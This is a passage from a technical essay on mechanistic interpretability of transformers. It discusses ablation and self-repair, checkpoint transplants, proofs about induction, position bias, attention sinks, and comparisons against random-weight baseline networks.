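To test whether a circuit is sufficient, we keep its components and set the others to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output perfectly, while the empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong with probability p. Minimality rules out {A, B}, because one of its components is unnecessary, but doesn't distinguish {A} from {B}. Neither does any other simplicity criterion that treats A and B alike, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

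To choose between these circuits, we have to compare their predictions when we set A or B to a chosen value. Intervening on a component outside a circuit doesn't change that circuit's prediction. The table gives the output in each case.

| Intervention | Network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
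| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. For instance, if we set A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but {B} predicts X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. So the larger circuit is the correct account of the network, but we would have rejected it for not being minimal.

Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value A would take in a run on the input X = 1. Researchers can do the same in a real network by copying an activation from one run into another. But in this example we knew in advance which components to set. Finding interventions that distinguish the candidates in a large network, where a backup may work only on some inputs, is an unsolved problem. Incompatible explanations can also get equally high scores.

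### When other components compensate

In the two-pathway network, B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In real networks, the remaining parts can change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *The Hydra Effect*. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its own output added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Then they ablated the layer by resampling, let the later layers recompute their outputs, and measured how far that logit fell.

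For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the preferred answer's logit by less than the layer's own contribution, even though later layers might also depend on what it computes. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower this logit, lowered it less. These changes were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would seem to add only 0.6.

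Earlier researchers had suggested that this self-repair is caused by dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network at each step and so should encourage backups. But this model had trained without dropout, so this one finished network is enough to show that self-repair can develop without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes break components and so favour networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

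Backups also exist in very small models. The transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* has two layers, with eight heads in the second. Ablating any one of these heads other than the strongest, Head 3, made almost no difference to accuracy. Ablating only Head 3 left accuracy at around 98%, as did ablating the other seven together. So the seven heads that looked dispensable one at a time could together replace Head 3.

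A network that still solves the task after an ablation does not refute conditional forcing if it has other copies of the supposedly compulsory mechanism. The heads that took over from Head 3 were also induction heads, so the network had lost only one copy. A network would be a counterexample only if it solved the task with no copies left.

### Heads that look right

Researchers often choose which heads to ablate by looking at where the heads attend. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether this works in the three models from the checkpoint study (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). For each task, Xu mean-ablated the five heads whose attention best fitted a pattern the task seemed to call for. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the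 average for the random sets in brackets.

| Task and heads chosen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, task-specific heads | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| John and Mary, name movers | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| Next item in a series, self-attending heads | −38 (−21) | −81 (−58) | −2 (−21) |

The method worked very well on the greater-than task in Pythia but hardly at all in OLMo. In OLMoE, the heads that mattered most for this task were previous-token heads, which have no obvious connection to comparing years.

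The controls matter most in the last row. Ablating the chosen heads in OLMo caused a drop of 81 points, but ablating random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58, probably because the layer is the network's first and everything later depends on it. The 81-point drop is therefore not decisive evidence that the chosen heads continue the series. In OLMoE, ablating random heads caused a larger drop than ablating the chosen ones.

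Pythia's name movers attend to the right name, yet the model did slightly better without them. Xu classes them as correlates of the behaviour, not causes. That conclusion may be premature, because other heads may have compensated for their loss. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points. When Xu ablated both groups together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model came to prefer the wrong name. If the two groups worked independently, accuracy should have fallen by only about 26 points. So the name movers seem to matter once the other group is gone, which ablating each group separately would not show.

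A comparison with random heads from the same network can show that the chosen heads are special within it. Showing that training made them special requires a comparison with networks whose weights are random, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

### Moving a finished head into an early checkpoint

Dahiya and Blondin combined ablation with checkpoints. They noticed that Pythia models get worse at the John and Mary task before they get better. The 160-million-parameter model starts near chance, and after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps it picks the right name only 32% of the time. Its general text prediction improves throughout this period. The same dip occurred in nine other training runs of this size, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights.

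At the low point, some heads already copy the repeated name, John, towards the output. The finished model has a head that counteracts this by attending to the second "John" and lowering that name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin found it by ablating each head of the finished model in turn and picking the one whose removal most reduced performance, measured as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing this head's output with its mean lowered the difference from 3.790 to 1.131. "Mary" typically went from being about 44 times as likely as "John" to about 3 times as likely. The model still chose correctly 78% of the time, so other components must contribute. Because the head was chosen for having the largest effect, the measured drop may be somewhat inflated.

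To learn about the head's development, they also moved it back in time, in two ways.

They first used an activation graft, inserting the fully trained head's output on the same prompt into the model at its low point. In the 160-million-parameter model, this improved the logit difference by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for a control head with an output of similar size. So the early model's later layers could already use the suppressing signal, but its head was not supplying it.

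A parameter transplant relies more on the early model. Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the early checkpoint and changed nothing else, so the transplanted head had to compute its output from what the early layers produced. The table shows the logit differences and how much of the gap between the early and finished models the transplant closed.

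| Model | Finished | Finished, head ablated | Low point | Low point with transplant | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 3.790 | 1.131 | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 3.093 | 1.337 | −0.702 | 1.876 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 3.226 | 1.634 | −0.543 | 0.984 | 41% |

In all three models, changing one head was enough to make the early checkpoint prefer the right name on average. As a control, transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once closed between −5% and 11% of the gap.

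Multiplying the early head's output by 16 only moved the 160-million-parameter model from −0.753 to −0.535, so the head was not just doing the right thing too weakly. It gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", which left little suppression to amplify. A thousand steps later, it gave the second "John" 85% of its attention.

These experiments show that, at the low point, the early layers already supplied inputs that the fully trained head could use, and that much of what was missing was in the head's own weights. Ablating only the fully trained model could not have shown this, nor that the effect of one intervention reversed during training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at the second "John", the fully trained model's logit difference fell by 4.123. At the low point, the same intervention raised the logit difference by 0.953, so information that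 the fully trained model needs had earlier been leading it to the wrong answer.

But a transplant can't explain why training gave the head those weights. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has started copying names, or that the training data may determine the order. They note that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

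### Intervening while the network learns

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* intervenes during training with a method called clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. One experiment trained the network eight times from the same random weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off from the start.

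Every head learned to solve the task almost perfectly by itself, though later than the full network did. So the network did not need several induction heads to learn the task, but having them made learning faster. Some heads did much less well when the researchers isolated them by ablation after training. This ablation measures what a head ended up doing, whereas clamping during training measures what it could have learned to do without the others.

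Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was also the first and strongest induction head in the full network. The architecture is the same for all eight heads, so Head 3's advantage probably came from its random starting weights. But starting weights alone don't determine a head's role. Head 1 was the third slowest when trained alone, yet it was the second to emerge in the full network. The researchers suggest that Head 3's presence may have helped Head 1 form sooner.

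In further experiments, they clamped other sets of activations and identified three processes that develop smoothly and together seem to produce the sudden fall in the loss. One of these is copying the label to the output, which earlier work had often assumed was easy to learn. It's hard to tell from a finished circuit which step delayed the others, since the circuit needs all of them. If researchers instead supply one step from the start of training, they can see whether the rest forms sooner.

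Chen and colleagues, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), intervened through the loss. They worked with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and suppressed syntactic attention, in which heads attend from a word to others that are grammatically related to it. A penalty of this kind changes the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = word-prediction loss + λ × amount of syntactic attention

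A larger λ penalises syntactic attention more heavily, so this attention must reduce the rest of the loss by more before training favours it. The penalty is less direct than clamping, which fixes an activation, but it can discourage a pattern in any head, so researchers don't need to know in advance which heads would learn it.

Intervening during training gives a network the chance to find another solution, which ablation after training does not. A network that fails after ablation may do so only because it came to depend on the removed component during training. If a network learns the task even though researchers suppressed a mechanism throughout training, and a search finds no other copy of it, then the architecture does not force every network that solves the task to use that mechanism.

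A failure to learn the task would be harder to interpret. There may be no solution without the mechanism, or training may have failed to find one. A penalty could also damage something else the network needs. Success is evidence against forcing by the architecture only if the network learned the task without the mechanism. The one-head runs don't meet this condition, because the remaining head presumably became an induction head each time.

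Clamping and penalties also leave the training data unchanged. They can show that one part of a circuit helps another to form, or that a network can learn a task in a different way. But if the circuit forms in every run, we can't tell from these experiments whether it forms because it lowers the loss on this data or because this architecture tends to produce it on almost any data.

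## Proofs of what an architecture forces: position bias and attention sinks

Checkpoints, ablation and clamping give evidence about particular trained networks. A proof can cover every setting of an architecture's weights, including settings that no training run would reach, so it is the natural way to test whether the architecture forces a behaviour. But theorems on this subject establish three different claims, and people often mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

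An impossibility theorem shows that no setting of the weights produces a given behaviour. A necessity theorem shows that every setting of the weights that solves a given task contains a certain mechanism, which is what conditional forcing means. An initialisation theorem shows that randomly initialised networks nearly always have a given property before training.

An initialisation theorem does not prove that the architecture forces a behaviour unconditionally. Both kinds of result cover nearly all settings of the weights, but what counts as "nearly all" depends on where the weights come from. Random starting weights are small and unrelated to one another. Training moves them to settings that a random draw would practically never produce, so a property that nearly all random networks share could be missing from every trained one.

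### Why one layer is not enough for induction

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but not in their one-layer models. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the architecture itself limits one-layer models, whatever their training. On long sequences, a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is vastly larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be.

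In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold part of the input. Alice holds n random bits, which fill every second place in the sequence. Bob holds the places in between, which he leaves blank except for a marker just before one of Alice's bits and another at the end. Induction means finding the earlier marker and repeating what followed it, so the right answer is the bit after Bob's first marker.

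In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. The query comes from the last token, which is always the marker. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her tokens without knowing where Bob put his first marker. She sends Bob her totals, and he adds his and computes the network's answer.

With h heads, m numbers in each head's output and p bits per number, Alice's message has about h × m × p bits. Alice doesn't know which of her bits Bob will need, so her message must let him recover any of them, which takes at least n bits. Therefore h × m × p must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

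With two layers, the first can tag the bit after Bob's marker so that the second can find it. The same product then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. For a million bits, this lowers the required product from roughly a million to a small multiple of 20.

The proof holds whatever function the feed-forward layers compute at each position, and regardless of training or data. So if a one-layer model never learns induction on very long sequences, that is not evidence about what its training data contained.

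The proof is less informative for short sequences. A layer with 12 heads of 64 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can carry about 12,000 bits, so the proof alone does not rule out such a layer handling a sequence with a few thousand bits. The proof shows that standard attention needs a second layer or enormous size to do the task, but not that the second layer must contain an induction head.

### Position bias before training

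Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Researchers call this "lost in the middle", and a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that a U shape exists before training, whereas many researchers attribute the pattern to training or to the way models encode positions.

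The argument starts with a model whose weights are random. Its queries and keys are not yet related, so all the scores are close to zero, and softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the positions that the causal mask allows. Position 3, for example, gives about a third of its attention to each of positions 1, 2 and 3. The residual stream carries each position's own content forward.

Four tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose each layer's output at a position is half its input at that position and half the equally weighted average that attention computes. The table shows how much each position's output then depends on each input to the layer.

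| Position | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |

After one layer, position 4 draws equally on positions 1, 2 and 3, so there is no preference for the beginning. A second layer changes this, because the positions that position 4 now draws on have themselves drawn on earlier ones. To find how much of the first token reaches position 4, we multiply along each route and add the results:

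(1/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 1/4) + (1/8 × 1/6) + (5/8 × 1/8) ≈ 0.255

The same sum gives 0.193 for the second token, 0.161 for the third and 0.391 for the fourth. The values form a U shape without any training.

The first token has a larger share than the second and third because every position can attend to it, which gives it more routes to the output. The last token has a large share because the residual connection preserves its content at that position. Without residual connections, the four shares after two layers would fall steadily from first to last: 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063.

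Chowdhury derives formulas for long sequences and any number of layers. Let x be a position as a fraction of the sequence's length, and H the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence of position x on the last position is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere. With two layers, it is ln(1/x), which falls from about 4.6 at 1% of the way through the text to 0.7 halfway through and 0 at the end.

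Residual connections turn this into a mixture. If attention has weight α in each of H layers, a share (1−α)^H of the influence on the last position comes from its own token without passing through attention. A share Hα(1−α)^(H−1) passes through attention in exactly one layer and comes equally from every part of the text. The rest passes through attention in two or more layers and comes more from the beginning.

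Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "factorial dead zone" where influence shrinks as 1/(H−1)!, a factor that comes from the formula without residual connections. For 24 layers, (H−1)! is about 2.6 × 10^22, so that formula gives the middle almost no influence. With residual connections, if attention has a weight of 1/24 in each of 24 layers, about 38% of the influence passes through exactly one attention layer, and the middle gets a proportionate share of that. Chowdhury acknowledges that such mixed routes raise the minimum influence, and found that the peak in a real 24-layer network was only about 100 times the trough.

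That network was Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter design from Alibaba, to which Chowdhury gave random weights. Chowdhury measured how much a small change to the input at each of 2,048 positions altered the network's final state at the last position. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Qwen2 encodes position by rotating queries and keys (RoPE), and switching this off made almost no difference. This is expected, because rotating a random vector leaves it just as random.

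So this untrained design has a U-shaped spread of influence, and its positional encoding is not the cause. Chowdhury's further claim that the left arm of the U is the true origin of attention sinks does not follow. A sink is a preference within a single head, but each head in these random networks attends almost evenly, and the preference for the beginning comes only from adding up routes through many layers. Xu found no sink heads at Pythia 1B's first checkpoint, where the weights were still essentially random.

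The four-token example also has a weakness, because its U shape disappears in deeper networks. The last token's share falls below its neighbour's at the fifth layer, and after eight layers the four shares are 0.79, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. The last tokens of a text can keep much influence in a deep network only if attention contributes far less than half of each layer's output.

### What remains of the bias after training

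In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention contributes in each layer of ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used the results to predict how influence on the last position is spread over a text, then compared the predictions with the influence they measured. Their error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length.

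| Weight of attention in each layer | Average error over 30 pairings of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| All (no residual connections) | 0.62 |
| One half | 0.60 |
| As measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The half-and-half rule does almost as badly as ignoring residual connections, because in a deep network both assign nearly all the influence to the first token.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove how each part of the design shifts influence along the text. The causal mask shifts it towards the beginning as layers accumulate. Stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour recent tokens keep it near the end. The proofs assume that later positions, on average, attend at least as far along the text as earlier ones do, which was very nearly true in the models they tested. To check this account, they scaled attention's contribution up or down in six of the models, and influence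 shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

It's harder to say how much of the match is due to the architecture. Five of the ten models use a positional encoding called ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For these models, the researchers could leave the tokens' content out of the scores and keep only the mask and the distance penalty. The errors were still only 0.02 to 0.15, so the broad spread of influence in these models seems to depend little on which words the heads have learned to attend to. But the measured weights come from trained networks, which Chowdhury objects makes the appeal to architecture partly circular.

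Chowdhury compared Qwen2-0.5B with random weights to the pretrained version on 200 texts. Both showed the U, but it was deeper in the pretrained network, with a peak-to-trough ratio of about 1,000 compared with about 100. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence spiked at the joins only in the pretrained network. In another run, sharp spikes appeared within about 50 training steps, while influence stayed low in the middle of the text.

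The U before training may not be the cause of the U after it. A network might learn to attend to both ends of ordinary text even if it started without a U, because the latest words usually matter most for predicting the next one and the opening often sets the topic. Training also made the U about ten times as deep. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the text, we need training data that favour no position.

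Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention-only networks on data of this kind. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query, and that item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places. To test for position bias, they put the same item in two places, counted the label at one of them as correct, and then swapped the places. A network with no bias would score the same both ways.

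Wu and colleagues found that their networks favoured the earlier position, and that the preference grew as they added layers. This happened with every positional encoding they tried, although encodings that favour recent tokens weakened the preference. The training data were neutral between positions, so the preference must have come from the architecture and the training procedure. This is good evidence of an inductive bias, but it doesn't show that every network of this design must have the preference, because a head can also learn to attend mostly to recent tokens.

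Wu and colleagues found a U shape, with accuracy lowest in the middle, only when they trained networks on data in which the answer was always in the first or last place, and only if the networks had a positional encoding. With just the causal mask, the networks learned to prefer the first place but not the last. In these experiments, then, the U shape depended on biased data, although the tilt towards the beginning appeared without it.

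This need not contradict Chowdhury, who measured influence and does not claim that it determines how accurately a model retrieves information. A network can be sensitive to a token and still use it badly. But the finding does mean that U-shaped influence in an untrained network can't by itself explain U-shaped accuracy in a trained one.

Wu and colleagues also prove that in a network made only of attention layers, with limits on the size of the weights, everything a position contains traces back to the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. This happens because softmax gives every allowed position some weight, so each layer shifts a little more influence to the first token.

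Deep language models do not collapse in this way, and Herasimchyk and colleagues show why residual connections might prevent it. The outcome depends on the weight of attention summed over all the layers. If this total stays bounded as layers are added, later tokens keep some influence. If it grows without limit, the first token ends up with all the influence. A fixed weight of one half leads to the second outcome, as the four-token example suggested. But every real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem gives only the direction of the effect, and its size has to be measured.

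### A sink that every solution needs

A softmax head must attend somewhere, even when it has nothing to contribute. It can still add almost nothing to the residual stream by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one kind of task, a single-layer network has no other way to do this, so it must form an attention sink.

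Each sequence in the task begins with a start token. One later token, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Every token contains a number that marks its type, and all but the start token also contain random content. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero.

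Ran-Milo based the task on the behaviour of attention heads that other researchers had found in real models. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and dormant on encyclopaedia text.

The theorem concerns a network that consists of one softmax attention head and nothing else. As its worst error on the task approaches zero, the attention that each non-trigger position gives the start token must approach 1, except on a set of sequences whose probability we can make as small as we like. The proof works by contradiction:

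1. The start position can attend only to itself, and it must output zero. So the start token must contribute almost nothing wherever a position attends to it.
2. Put an ordinary token in second place. It can attend to the start token and to itself, and it must also output zero. The start token contributes almost nothing, so the ordinary token's own contribution must be close to zero too. Either it gets almost no attention or its value is almost zero.
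3. The same holds in longer sequences, because adding tokens can only lower the softmax weights of those already there. So if ordinary tokens get substantial attention at non-trigger positions, their values must be almost zero.
4. Now take the sequence made up of the start token, an ordinary token z and the trigger. The right output at the trigger is the average of z and the trigger. If we replace z with a different token z′, the right output changes by half the difference between them. But if the values of z and z′ are both almost zero, neither can affect the output directly. Swapping them might change how much attention the trigger gets, but that moves the output along a single line, and the content varies in more directions than one. The network must therefore get at least one of the two sequences wrong.
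5. So ordinary tokens can get almost no attention at non-trigger positions. The weights add up to one, and the start token gets what is left.

A similar argument covers the positions after the trigger.

Step 5 depends on softmax. Ran-Milo also constructs a perfect solution without a sink, using ReLU attention. This replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights add up to one, so at a non-trigger position every weight can be zero and the head outputs zero. When trained on sequences of 16 tokens, a softmax head gave the start token nearly all its attention at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU head gave it almost none and was about as accurate.

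With random weights, the softmax head's attention is roughly even, so the sixteenth position gives the start token about a sixteenth of its attention. After training, it gives the start token nearly all of its attention. The sink therefore emerges during training, and someone who infers learning from the presence of a circuit would conclude that the sink was learned.

The attention sink is a counterexample to the simple inference, at least if "learned" is supposed to exclude "forced". If a researcher blocks attention to the start token, softmax has to divide all the attention among tokens with real content, and the head outputs something where it should output zero. The sink therefore also matters under ablation, so both premises of the inference are true, and the researcher would conclude that the head learned to use a sink. But every accurate head of this design has one, whatever data it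 was trained on.

Whether the network needs a sink still depends on the data. If every position after the start token had to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, a head could attend evenly to those tokens, and the task would need no sink. The architecture therefore forces a sink only when the data define a task that needs one.

The theorem is much weaker for networks with several layers of softmax attention. Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained network with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks. The theorems also leave out residual connections and feed-forward layers. Ran-Milo's experiments with several layers included residual connections, and those networks formed sinks too, but a handful of trained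 networks can't prove that every solution has one.

Real language models also differ from the task. A head may not need to output exactly zero, since later components can compensate for a small unwanted output, and real text may contain several tokens that a head could safely attend to. So the theorem gives a good reason why a softmax head that is usually idle would use a sink, but it does not explain why more than 90% of the heads in some Llama models have one at the first position.

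### Two accounts of the first-position sink

Even if every solution needs a sink, different networks can produce it with different components. Two studies from 2026 trace the first-position sink in trained language models, and their explanations of its cause seem at first to conflict.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, by Ran-Milo and two colleagues, studies the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. This bias changes each position's attention score by an amount that doesn't depend on where the query comes from, and it raises the first position's score by far the most.

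The boost begins with GPT-2's positional encoding, a learned vector that the model adds to the token at each position. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with three entries more than 15 standard deviations from the average. In later layers, the key matrices and the query bias together give those entries a heavy weight.

The researchers tested this account by changing one part at a time. In most of the later layers, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text to the first position.

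| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the positional encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Skip all the feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

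The sink depends on the positional encoding and hardly at all on which word comes first. Removing the query bias or the three key entries weakens the sink but does not eliminate it, so it also has other sources.

Peng and colleagues trace the sink in Llama models to the causal mask, which spares the first position's attention output from averaging. They use a simple model to show why this makes the output larger. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and that any two of them have an average dot product of r. If a position spreads its attention with weights p, the expected squared length of its output is

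r + (1 − r) × Σ p²

The first position has a single weight of 1, so the result is 1. If r is 0.3 and a position attends evenly to four tokens, the result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4, or about 0.48. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a start token, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. The feed-forward layers turn this difference in length into a large vector in a fixed direction.

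Peng and colleagues conclude that the sink arises purely from the structure of causal attention. The evidence supports this for Llama in the sense that the sink needs no particular word in first place, but their own results count against the stronger claim that training plays no part. They trained models with about a billion parameters and no start token. By the same 30% threshold as in their Llama measurements, the share of heads with a first-position sink rose from 10% after 20 billion tokens of training to 80% after 100 billion. The causal mask makes the first position different from the outset, but the network has to learn the weights that detect and use the difference.

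The two accounts can both be true of the models they describe. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, so the first position is already marked. Llama has no such vectors and has to recognise the first position in some other way. Loosely speaking, an early feed-forward layer in both models turns a sign of the first position into an unusually large vector, and later heads attend to it. The two models do this with different weights, so at that level of description their circuits are different.

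They would conflict if Peng and colleagues' explanation were meant to cover every model. When the GPT-2 researchers gave position 1 the positional encoding of position 2, only 3% of the original attention remained, even though the causal mask was still in place and the first position could still attend only to itself. So in that trained network, the mask's asymmetry is not enough to sustain the sink.

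The GPT-2 study notes that no part of its circuit is essential to transformers in general. Sinks also form in models without query biases, in models without feed-forward layers, and in models without positional encodings. The researchers suggest that sinks meet a need that training satisfies with whatever parts are available. That fits Ran-Milo's theorem, but sinks could also be the solution that training finds most easily in all these designs, even if each design allows others. We can't tell which explanation is right just from finding the same behaviour in many architectures.

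### Architectures that remove the sink

If sinks form because softmax heads have no other way to produce a near-zero output, giving them another way should remove the sinks. ReLU attention removes them in Ran-Milo's small networks. Gated Attention removes them in language models by adding a learned gate that can scale down a head's output regardless of where the head attends.

Peng and colleagues trained several versions of a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. One used Gated Attention. Another, Force-sink Masking, encouraged a sink by reserving some entries of the residual stream for the first position and the rest for all other positions. They gave the standard model extra feed-forward weights to match the size of the gates. These are the results at one learning rate, with scores averaged over five tests of language understanding.

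| Version | Heads with a first-position sink | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 52.3 |
| Gated Attention | 0.5% | 54.6 |
| Force-sink Masking | 71.3% | 54.6 |

The gated model had almost no sinks and did better than the standard one, so predicting text does not in itself require sinks. This is what we would expect from Ran-Milo's analysis, because the gate removes the constraint the proof depends on.

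Peng and colleagues argue that forming a sink early is good for a model, but the table gives that claim little support, because the versions with the fewest and the most sinks scored equally well. The standard model's results don't support it either. As they raised the learning rate over three values, its share of heads with a sink rose from 54% to 68% and then fell to 33%, while its test score rose each time. The layers and the data were the same in all three runs, so the share also depends a good deal on how the network is trained.

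None of this shows that an ordinary softmax language model could do without sinks, because a model with gates has a different architecture. A counterexample would be an ordinary softmax model that predicts text just as well without any sinks.

One result from Peng and colleagues comes close. In Mistral-7B, 87% of heads have a first-position sink when the text begins with the model's start token. When they removed that token, the figure fell below 2%, and the model's average loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They suggest that Mistral relies on the start token's embedding because it trained with sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can no longer attend directly to the first one. The sliding window may not fully explain the result, since Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which sinks still formed on the first token under such a window. Peng and colleagues also counted only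 sinks at the first position, so the sinks may have moved to another token.

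## Running the same analysis on networks with random weights

Proofs like these cover only a few tasks and architectures. Researchers can run a much easier check on any network by giving the same architecture random weights and repeating their analysis. If they get the same result, that result is not evidence that training produced anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Someone who runs 1,000 independent tests at the 5% level should expect about 50 false positives.

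The researchers got a similar result from BERT with random weights. When they ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal values correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations, but it would not help with results that are well above chance and no better than a random network's. The researchers propose a different test for those.

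### The test

The test compares the trained network with B networks that have the same architecture and random weights. Researchers choose a score, such as the accuracy of a circuit, and run the whole analysis on every network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training had made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equivalent to one more random network, and with B random networks it would have a 1 in B + 1 chance of scoring highest. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The added 1 counts the trained network itself, and without it p could be zero. With 20 random networks and none scoring as high, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks and three scoring as high, p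 is 4/101, or 0.040.

Any search is part of the analysis, so a researcher who picks the best head in the trained network must also pick the best head in each random one.

Testing every layer separately makes a false positive more likely, as in the salmon study. For 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives about 0.0042. A test with 100 random networks cannot reach that threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The test would need at least 239 random networks to reach it.

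### Three experiments with probes

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal values. If it succeeds, those values contain information about the property, though the network may not use that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with probes, each on 100 networks with random weights.

In the first experiment, probes used BERT's average activations over a film review to predict whether the review was positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those at the same layer of the networks with random weights.

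A random network still gives each word its own code, so the average of these codes over a text roughly records which words occur in it. A probe trained on labelled reviews can then learn that "dreadful" suggests a negative review. In that case the knowledge about sentiment is in the probe, and the network only has to give different words different codes.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew steadily in the later layers, although it never reached statistical significance.

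In the second experiment, which used parts of speech such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is available from the word alone (for example, "the" is always an article), and random layers preserve it. They suggest trying a property that a linear probe can't read off the individual tokens. Induction would qualify, because the right answer depends on what followed the current token when it appeared earlier in the text.

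For the third, the researchers used Pythia-160M and trained probes to predict places' latitude and longitude from their names. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers made the coordinates harder to read, and R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the last layer their R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random ones. A small gain can be this many standard deviations because the random networks all share the same embeddings and probably score almost alike.

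Training also put geographic information into the embeddings, so this control separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain, both of which come from the data.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of latents, nearly all of which are zero. Each latent has a direction, and adding up the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's value, should roughly restore the original activations. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognisable feature, such as legal language, so researchers can describe circuits in terms of features.

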